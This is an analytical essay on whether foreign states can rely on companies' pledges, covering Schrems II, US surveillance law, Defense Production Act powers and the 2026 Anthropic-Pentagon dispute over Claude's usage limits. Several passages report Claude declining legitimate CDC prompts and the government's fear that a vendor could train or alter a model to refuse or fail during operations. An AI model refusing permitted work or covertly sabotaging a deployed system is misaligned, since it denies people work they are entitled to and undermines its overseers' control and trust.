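Schrems had used Facebook since 2008. Like every user in the EU, he had a contract with Facebook Ireland, which sent at least some of its users' data to American servers belonging to its parent, Facebook Inc. In June 2013, the month the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance, Schrems asked the Irish regulator to stop the transfers. The regulator refused, because the European Commission had formally found that an arrangement called Safe Harbour protected the data adequately. The CJEU struck down that finding in October 2015. Facebook Ireland then told the regulator that it relied on standard contractual clauses for a large part of its transfers.

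These clauses are a model contract that the Commission wrote for European senders of data and their recipients abroad. Facebook Inc., as the recipient, promised to process the data only on Facebook Ireland's behalf and under its instructions. It warranted that it had no reason to believe American law would stop it from doing so. It had to notify Facebook Ireland promptly if the law changed for the worse or if it could not comply for any other reason. European regulators could audit it, and users who suffered damage from a breach could claim compensation, normally from Facebook Ireland.

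The contract also contained an exception for legal compulsion. Facebook Inc. had to report binding demands for data from law enforcement "unless otherwise prohibited", and a footnote allowed it to follow laws that went no further than necessary in a democratic society, for instance to protect national security. The CJEU read this exception narrowly. A recipient that was legally barred from disclosing a demand still had to tell its European partner that it could no longer comply with the contract. If it obeyed a law that went further than necessary, it broke the contract, even if it had no lawful alternative.

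### What American law allows

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress introduced it in 2008 to legalize a wiretapping programme from the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

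Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the categories of foreign intelligence they want. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews these certifications. Intelligence officials then choose the targets, and the court does not examine whether they have chosen the right people. Under the PRISM programme, internet companies must give the National Security Agency (NSA) all communications to and from a "selector", such as an email address. Under the Upstream programme, the operators of the internet's main cables and switches must let the NSA copy and filter the traffic.

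The agencies use these powers to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). If a large American provider promises never to hand over any foreign user's messages, the chance of compulsion, *c*, is therefore close to 1.

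Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, allows the NSA to tap data on its way to the United States through cables on the Atlantic floor, according to findings by the Irish High Court that the CJEU took as its starting point. No statute governs this activity and no court reviews it. The company receives no order that it could resist, so Facebook could have kept every promise in its contract while the NSA read unencrypted messages in transit.

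Europeans had little chance of challenging either kind of surveillance. The Fourth Amendment, the main constitutional protection against unlawful searches, does not cover EU citizens abroad, and American courts reject claimants who cannot show that the surveillance affected them personally. A 2014 presidential directive, PPD-28, required the agencies to keep collection "as tailored as feasible", but it allowed bulk collection. When the CJEU asked, the US government conceded that the directive gave individuals no rights they could enforce in court.

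### Why the clauses survived

The CJEU reasoned that the contractual clauses bind only the companies that sign them, so they could not bind the American authorities, which had not signed. Where local law lets the authorities interfere with the data, the contract alone may therefore fail to protect it, even if the recipient tries to honor the contract's terms.

The Irish regulator thought this defect might make the clauses invalid everywhere. The court disagreed, because the same clauses are used for transfers to every country, and some countries' laws allow the recipient to comply with them. The clauses' validity depended on whether the system stopped transfers when a recipient could not comply, and the court found that it did. The European sender must check the destination's law before it transfers anything. If that law falls short, the sender must add safeguards that make up for it, or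 stop if no safeguard is good enough. If the sender carries on anyway, the regulator must step in.

The court thus put the burden of proof on anyone relying on the promise. A European company now had to find out for itself what the American government did with its users' data, rather than rely on a signed contract and leave that work to the users.

### Why Privacy Shield fell

Privacy Shield, the 2016 successor to Safe Harbour, came closer to a promise by the state. American companies certified that they would follow privacy principles, and the US government added written assurances, including letters from the secretary of state and the office of the director of national intelligence. On that basis the Commission found that the United States protected Europeans' data adequately. The CJEU declared this finding invalid, so companies could no longer transfer data under it.

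The principles contained a broad exception for "national security, public interest, or law enforcement requirements". The CJEU concluded that when American law conflicted with the principles, companies had to disregard the principles. It then asked whether American law itself contained adequate limits and found two failures.

The CJEU's first objection concerned proportionality. Under EU law, a statute that permits surveillance must define the limits of that surveillance. The court found no such limits in Section 702 for foreigners whom the agencies might target, and it found that bulk collection under Executive Order 12333 also lacked clear limits.

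The CJEU also held that the ombudsperson the United States had created to handle Europeans' complaints did not amount to a remedy before an independent court. The ombudsperson belonged to the State Department and reported to the secretary of state, who could dismiss her without any special safeguard. Nothing showed that she could issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

Privacy Shield failed even though the US government itself had given the assurances. Its official letters would have counted for more if someone outside the executive branch could have enforced them.

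### Safeguards against a government order

The ruling left companies to work out which additional safeguards would be good enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, finalized recommendations on this in June 2021. It advised that contractual and organizational measures alone "will generally not overcome access" by foreign authorities under a law that falls short of European standards, and that in some situations only a technical measure can work (EDPB, 2021).

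Encryption passes the test under strict conditions. The sender must encrypt the data before transmission, with a method strong enough to withstand the foreign state's computing power for as long as the data need protection. The keys must stay with the sender, or with a trusted body in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection. An American storage company can then comply fully with an order without handing over readable data. If the American company holds the keys, the safeguard fails, because the duty under Section 702 may extend to them.

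| Arrangement | What the American company could hand over | Is the safeguard adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted backup, keys held in Europe | Illegible data | Yes, if the encryption is strong enough |
| Research data without names, with the identifying information held in Europe | Data that it cannot link to a person | Yes, if nobody can single people out by other means |
| Encrypted data, keys held by the American company | The data and the keys | No |
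| Cloud service that has to read the data | Readable data | No |
| Promise to resist, with readable data | Readable data, if resistance fails | Generally no |

The cloud service matters most for AI. Mondaq's *EDPB releases recommendations for supplementary measures for transfers of personal data* explains that the board's draft of November 2020 had already ruled out safeguards for cloud providers that need access to data "in the clear", meaning in readable form. An ordinary chatbot has to read a prompt to answer it, so an American AI company that promises privacy to its European users is in much the same position as this cloud provider.

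The EDPB does, however, let a company transfer data without further safeguards if it can document that the authorities do not apply the troublesome law to data of that kind. In the earlier terms, the company may show that *c* is low even though *r* is too. But it cannot rely mainly on the recipient's statement that no agency has ever asked it for data. The EDPB will consider such a statement only if the law allows the recipient to speak freely about requests, and even then the absence of requests is not decisive by itself. Huawei's statement to the British parliamentary committee would have failed this standard, and an American company's might too.

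### The American repair

Meta, Facebook's parent company, kept transferring data under standard clauses after the ruling. It added safeguards, but the Irish regulator found in May 2023 that these did not make up for the defects in American law. The regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers within about five months.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14086 before that deadline, in October 2022. It requires American signals intelligence to be necessary for a recognized intelligence priority and proportionate to it. It lists the purposes for which agencies may collect data and forbids others, such as suppressing dissent. Agencies may still collect data in bulk, but for a shorter list of purposes. The president can add purposes, and can keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

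The order also created a two-stage review. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance complains through a regulator at home, and a civil liberties officer in the office of the director of national intelligence investigates. The complainant can then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and whose decisions bind the agencies. The court sits within the executive branch, under a regulation issued by the attorney general. Complainants never learn whether an agency was watching them. They all receive the same reply, which states that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy.

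On 10 July 2023 the European Commission again found American data protection adequate, under the new EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and Meta could continue its transfers. The finding was possible because the US government had accepted limits on its surveillance and a form of review, not because Meta had shown that its own promises were more reliable.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that the agencies could still collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court upheld the Commission's decision on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). It considered the safeguards for the review court's judges sufficient and held that review after collection could be enough. But it assessed American law as it stood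 in July 2023 and left it to the Commission to respond to later changes.

Latombe appealed to the CJEU. In May 2026, Scott wrote in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* that the judges would not hear the appeal before the end of that year. The Framework was still in force in November 2026.

### Changes since 2023

In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency that examines counterterrorism and surveillance programmes. That left one member, too few for a quorum. Executive Order 14086 asks the board to review how the agencies apply the new limits and how the complaints procedure works, and the Commission had cited this oversight in its decision. A federal judge held two of the removals unlawful in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended that judgment. The limits stayed in force, but outsiders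 lost one of the few bodies that could have told them whether the agencies were complying.

A second challenge came from the US Supreme Court, which ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cannot be independent of the president. The FTC polices the promises that companies make under the Framework. noyb, the organization that Schrems founded, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the ruling has major implications for transfers. But in November 2026 the American and European officials in charge said that the ruling did not threaten the Framework's core (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). These officials run the Framework, so they had good reason to sound confident. Still, they have a point that the limits on surveillance come from the executive order rather than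 from the FTC.

A president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress. An attorney general could likewise rewrite the regulation that protects the review court's judges.

Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. The House of Representatives had voted 235 to 191 in April to extend it to April 2029, but in June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The surveillance continues because the law allows collection until the secret court's most recent yearly approval expires on 17 March 2027, and companies must still hand over what the agencies request.

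The lapse may have made it slightly easier for companies to resist. McDaniel reports that some lawmakers feared companies would use it to challenge the demands in court and stop supplying data in the meantime, though advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. Banner and Backbone reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later testified that collection had not fallen substantially but still wanted a prompt renewal so that companies would not refuse to comply. His concern suggests that *r* in the United States is low but not zero.

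Foreigners have little to gain from the reforms under discussion in Washington. The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans, and a European or Chinese user could remain a lawful target either way. Mother Jones reports that the administration is pressing for renewal before January 2027 because the incoming Democratic Congress would probably demand stronger warrant rules.

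### Microsoft's testimony and its European commitments

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give data on French citizens to the American government under an American order without the consent of the French authorities. He said he could not, but that this had never happened. He added that Microsoft examined such orders closely and resisted those without a proper legal basis.

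Carniaux's answer would have been the same wherever the servers were located. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must produce data they control in response to a valid order, even if they store it abroad. His candid reply illustrates why the EDPB gives so little weight to the fact that a company has never received a particular kind of order, since it may still have to obey the first one.

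The guarantee was also hard to give because it covered so many people. If the chance of a successful American demand for any one person's data is 1 in 10,000 a year, a promise to that person would hold for the year with probability 0.9999. If the demands are independent, the same promise to 100,000 people would hold for all of them with probability 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. An honest company could therefore reassure nearly every individual and still refuse to make the promise to everyone.

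Microsoft had made its own commitments to European customers on 30 April 2025, six weeks before the hearing. It promised to contest, in court if necessary, any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the Commission. It also promised to have a board of European nationals oversee its European data centres, and to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Microsoft had to suspend service. In June it announced that European staff would control remote access to customers' data in its European data centres, and that customers could hold encryption keys themselves.

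Microsoft's promise to go to court has some substance, because the company has done so before. From 2013 it fought an American warrant for emails it stored in Dublin, and an appeals court ruled in its favour in 2016. While the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which gave prosecutors the power that the appeals court had said they lacked.

Yahoo had less success with intelligence orders. In 2007 it refused demands under the Protect America Act, a short-lived predecessor of Section 702. The secret surveillance court ordered it to comply, and a higher court rejected its appeal in 2008. The government had threatened a fine of $250,000 a day, more than three times the highest total fine for refusing technical support under China's Cybersecurity Law. But unlike any known Chinese company, Yahoo could argue in court that the demands were unlawful.

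These cases suggest that *r* is higher in the United States than in China, especially when the law is unclear, but also that a legal victory may not last. Microsoft's technical and organizational steps are more useful to a foreign customer than its willingness to sue, but only where Microsoft does not need to read the data. A French ministry can hold the encryption keys to its own archive, but an AI assistant on Microsoft's servers ordinarily has to read the text to summarize it.

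### From personal data to AI pledges

Schrems II is good evidence that foreign governments can reasonably discount a company's promise even when it is sincere. The CJEU based its ruling on US surveillance law, even though Facebook came from an allied country. It did not find that Facebook had lied or ask whether an agency had ever read Schrems's messages, and it treated the authorities' access to personal data as an interference with fundamental rights whether or not anyone suffered from it. A Chinese official could cite the ruling as grounds for giving little weight to an American AI company's promise.

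The official would still have to estimate how likely a government is to abuse its powers, because a defence ministry needs that estimate to decide how much to spend on its own forces and how to respond in a crisis. A court can decide whether a country's law gives individuals the required rights without making that estimate. The ruling also did not imply that the United States was hostile to Europe. Most EU members relied on American protection through NATO both before and after the judgment.

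Europe also had leverage because the data originated on its territory and its regulators could stop the flow. An American official quoted by Scott described a transatlantic economic relationship worth $9.8 trillion, much of which depends on data transfers. That gave Washington a strong commercial reason to accept limits on its agencies. A rival state that worries about an American company's pledge to refuse military work has no comparable flow to suspend. The models, the staff and the Pentagon are all in the United States, and the rival may already have shut the company out of its market.

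The review procedure that satisfied the Commission would be hard to extend to a rival. Executive Order 14086's general limits on surveillance protect people of every nationality, but only people from "qualifying states" can use its complaints procedure. The attorney general designates these states, and one condition is that the designation serves American national interests. The EU qualifies, but China does not. Even if it did, its government would have to accept a secret review by a body within the American executive, and a reply that neither confirms nor denies surveillance. An ally can accept this because it mostly trusts the people who run the procedure, but a rival would want to inspect the files, which no intelligence service would allow.

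A rival would also be more concerned about later changes than the General Court, which could judge American law as of July 2023 and leave those changes to the Commission. If the rival fears a later turn to aggression, as the one in Patell and Guest's model does, an order that the next president can revoke offers limited reassurance. The order is at least some evidence about the American state, which issued it and whose agencies are bound by its limits.

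## The Anthropic dispute and US defense production and procurement powers

Surveillance law mainly affects promises about personal data. A rival state worried about military AI would look instead at the US government's powers to order a company to supply the military or to exclude it from government business. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the US secretary of war threatened Anthropic with both because the company would not drop two limits on military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic's lawsuits made emails and internal memoranda public, so a foreign official can trace how the government tried to compel the company.

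### Orders and information demands under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defense and to perform it before its other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who receives them and on what conditions. He could use a priority order to put the military ahead of an AI company's commercial customers for computing time, or an allocation order to reserve part of a data centre for defense work.

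Anyone who willfully disobeys an order faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is smaller than the one for refusing technical support to the Chinese police, but the prison term is much longer than the fifteen days' detention in China's National Intelligence Law. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce the order, where the company can dispute it before an independent judge.

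Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies by regulation or subpoena and inspect their records. President Biden relied on the Act in October 2023 to order developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue another. Regular reports like these would tend to raise *c*, because officials would know more about what they could demand.

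Under Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, a customer cannot recover damages from a company that breaks a commercial contract to fill a priority order. The Act thus adds an exception for legal compulsion to American companies' contracts, even when the contracts don't include one.

Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, but section 707 is one of the few provisions with no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending bill moved the date to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The Act was therefore in force in November 2026, but most of it would expire within weeks unless Congress acted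 again. A separate bill would renew it for five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

The expiry date should give a foreign government little reassurance. Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the last forty years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one in October and November 2025. The first lapse covered the entire 1991 Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used other statutes to keep priority orders going.

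The Act originally also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining powers let him direct a company's output without taking the company.

### Could an order remove a model's limits?

Lawyers disagree about whether a priority order could force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions. Title I covers services as well as goods, and the president may direct an order to anyone he finds capable of carrying it out. Courts usually defer to him on what national defense requires. There is also a precedent for ordering a product that a company has never sold. In March 2020 President Trump invoked Title I to make General Motors produce ventilators, but the company was already preparing to make them with a specialist firm, and nobody challenged the order in court.

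The best arguments against such an order come from the government's regulations, which allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regularly established terms, since every version of its policy for the military had contained them, and that an unrestricted Claude was a product it had never sold.

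Both arguments had weaknesses. Anthropic had already relaxed other terms for the military, so a judge might have thought its terms were negotiable. And because the two limits were in a contract, the government could have asked for the same model with two clauses deleted. The claim that this was a new product would be much stronger if the order required Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. Anthropic might then also object that the government was compelling it to speak, because a model's answers reflect its maker's choices. No court has ruled on that argument for an order of this kind.

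In June 2026, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to speed up munitions production during the war with Iran. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that he used a section that lets companies and the government make voluntary agreements. Since no manufacturer had to be forced, this recent use of the Act doesn't settle the matter either.

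### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The government can also refuse to deal with a company and make its contractors do the same. Two statutes allow this when a supplier poses a "supply chain risk", and they define the risk differently.

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that hostile states could tamper with the military's computer systems through a global supply chain. It lets the secretary of defense keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons. The secretary may use this power only to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Before excluding a supplier, he must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

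The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) quotes its definition of supply chain risk, which includes the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. An agency must normally hear from the supplier before excluding it, but can postpone this step if it finds an urgent national security interest. Anthropic had to sue in two courts at once because challenges under § 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while challenges under § 3252 go to an ordinary district court.

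Neither statute lets the government force a company to supply anything. An exclusion pressures a company to abandon its pledge only through lost business, so a company that accepts the loss can keep its pledge.

### From negotiation to designation

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts neither side contested. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) had given Anthropic its 2025 award and, after eighteen months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's two limits were in place throughout, and the department did not treat them as a security risk.

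In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. Amodei said that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

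On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" wording in every departmental contract for AI services. After that, Michael could hardly exempt Anthropic without departing from a general policy.

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain its services without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. The judge later held this contradiction against the government.

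Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred an army boot maker from using Claude for its accounts. Hegseth signed formal determinations under both statutes on 3 March.

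The department's only written analysis was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after the public announcement. He argued that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and might disable or alter Claude during a war. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction in California on 26 March. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that § 3252 concerns covert acts by adversaries, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier a saboteur. She also found that Hegseth had not shown that he considered less intrusive measures. The department could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered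 to help it do so.

Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. The president and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic for its rhetoric and ideology when they announced the sanctions, and Michael's memorandum cited the company's hostility "through the press" as a reason for distrust. The government no longer defended the ban on all commercial dealings and conceded that no statute authorized it.

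On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the separate exclusion under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. According to the National Law Review, the majority reasoned that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

| Issue | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
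|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Relevant conduct | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulation, with or without bad intent |
| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice to the company | Required beforehand | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from defense systems and defense work upheld |

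The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference between the decisions, and on that point both courts could be right. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive, partly because Lin was also judging the president's order to all agencies and the ban on commercial dealings, which went far beyond choosing a supplier. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion that looked more like an ordinary purchasing decision. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential.

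Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the ruling would force a contractor to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She argued that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not American companies that openly build safety restrictions into their products. Henderson is a Republican appointee, like the two judges in the majority, so party does not explain the split.

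After the two rulings, Anthropic could again sell to civilian agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the military, but not in their work for the department. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advised contractors in October that the exclusion under § 4713 "remains in force".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its judges. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it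 on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet announced a decision. The government's appeal against the California injunction had been on hold in another appeals court, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What Anthropic could enforce and see

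Anthropic could not stop the military from crossing the two lines, although a foreign government that read its pledge might have assumed that it could. The California court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Once the department or its main contractor had installed a model, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. A monitoring tool in the government version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not intervene.

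Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts. If an officer had used Claude to sift through millions of Americans' messages, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor who disclosed it. If Anthropic had assured a foreign government that nobody had misused Claude, the assurance would therefore have been weak evidence, because the company would not have known. Huawei's denial was also weak evidence, but because of secrecy rules.

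The D.C. Circuit took a different view of Anthropic's technical influence. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". Claude had, for example, declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the California court, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

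Both courts accepted that Anthropic could not manipulate a model already in use. The government had abandoned its claim to the contrary, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rulings. The courts differed over how much weight to give training before delivery. Anthropic could in principle train a future Claude to refuse targeting tasks, but the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. An open refusal would probably show up in those tests, and the department could then reject the version or buy another model.

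The military can easily ignore a limit that an American company sets only in a contract. If the company trains the limit into the model, a foreign government has better grounds to believe in it, but under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the training can itself justify excluding the company.

The wording of the two limits also matters abroad. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans. The policy for the military expressly permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, so a Chinese or Iranian official would have gained nothing from the ban. The limit on lethal autonomous warfare could protect foreigners, but Anthropic defended it largely by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, an objection that would disappear if a later model were. Michael also testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to a red line if the department called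 in real time, which the department would probably do in a crisis.

### Other vendors and the arithmetic of substitution

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said that, like Anthropic, it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

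The text OpenAI published was narrower than that description. It barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department can rewrite its own policy, so part of the limit depended on the customer it was meant to restrain. In March OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in a message to staff that the press later obtained. He was a competitor who had just lost the contract, but the published text gives his criticism some support.

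Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work a few days earlier. Google reportedly agreed to "any lawful government purpose" in April. Its contract described autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and domestic mass surveillance as unintended uses, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. These companies kept some language about restraint but left the military to decide what the law allowed.

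A short calculation shows how much the other vendors weaken a single refusal. Suppose that four companies could each provide what the department wants, and that each would refuse with a chance of 0.3. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081,

or about 0.008. The department gets what it wants more than 99 times in 100. After one company has refused, the chance that the other three also refuse is still only 0.3³, or 0.027. For four independent companies to withhold the capability with a chance of 0.3, each would have to refuse with a chance of about 0.74.

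If the four always decide together, the chance that all refuse is 0.3, about 37 times as high as when they decide separately. Companies might decide together because they had signed a binding agreement, or because their engineers would leave any firm that gave in. OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's exclusion in February, which rules out perfect coordination. Thirty-eight people who work in the field supported Anthropic in a court brief, but their employers did not all follow.

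Even a united refusal might not be final. Suppose the government responded with a Defense Production Act order covering all four companies, and the chance of successful resistance was 0.2, as in the earlier example. The chance that the military ended up without the capability would fall from 0.3 to 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2). If the companies decided independently, it would be less than 0.002. The military could also download a model whose weights had been published, and its developer could no longer refuse.

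The calculation treats the four models as equally good, which overstates how easily the department could replace Claude. The president allowed up to six months for the transition, and Anthropic had been the first company to deploy a frontier model on classified networks, according to the National Law Review. A refusal can therefore cause delay or temporarily leave the military with a worse system. Either could matter to a rival in the first weeks of a war. However, the department kept its installed copies of Claude during the transition, and Anthropic could not switch them off.

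### How a foreign government might read the outcome

On a favourable reading, the dispute gives outsiders good reason to trust Anthropic. The company kept its two limits when the government threatened it and after the sanctions began, although it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It then persuaded a federal judge that much of the government's response was unlawful. The judge published her reasons, quoted the government's internal emails and restrained the secretary of war during a dispute about national security.

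A foreign analyst should raise the estimate of Anthropic's sincerity, *s*, on this evidence, and also the estimate of its resistance, *r*, though mainly for threats and exclusions. A company can withstand an exclusion by accepting the loss, but to withstand a priority order it would have to disobey the law or win in court. Hegseth never issued Anthropic such an order.

The outcome can also be read less favourably. The military ended the dispute with other suppliers on terms close to those it wanted, and with a ruling that let it keep Anthropic out of defense work. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process, and the D.C. Circuit's decision gives them more reason for that fear. A board considering a limit on military use now has to weigh the chance that the government will call the company a security risk, and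 some firms may decide never to make the pledge.

The second reading is more useful to a rival that wants to know what the American military will be able to do. Anthropic's refusal showed that one company would not consent, but it did not remove autonomous weapons from American plans, and Anthropic never claimed it would.

The government's behaviour is more direct evidence about the state, but it is easy to read too much into it. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January applied to every AI supplier and showed that his department would not let companies set limits stricter than the law. This does not mean the department intended to do what Anthropic prohibited, and its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. A restrained government might object to a supplier's veto as strongly as an aggressive one, since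 both would want elected officials to command the armed forces. The memorandum should therefore change a foreign government's beliefs only slightly.

The state still had access to Anthropic's technology after the designation. In April 2026 the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and discussed cooperation with the White House. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. A foreign intelligence service that stopped counting Anthropic as an American military supplier in March would have been wrong within weeks.

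The availability of substitutes may also explain why the government did not carry out its other threat, a priority order under the Defense Production Act. Such an order would have forced the government to defend an untested reading of the Act, and it had less reason to take that risk while OpenAI and others were willing to supply it. If one company had a capability that no competitor could match, its refusal would deprive the military of that capability, so *c* would be much higher. A foreign government should therefore be careful about applying the February result to a company without close rivals.

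## Export orders, state shareholdings and nationalization

Less than four months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, his administration cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models. Such an export order limits what a company may do but leaves its managers in charge. A state can also gain a say in the company's decisions, or take the company over.

### The export order of June 2026

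On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US secretary of commerce, about two of its models. Fable 5 had been released to the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected organizations could use it. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

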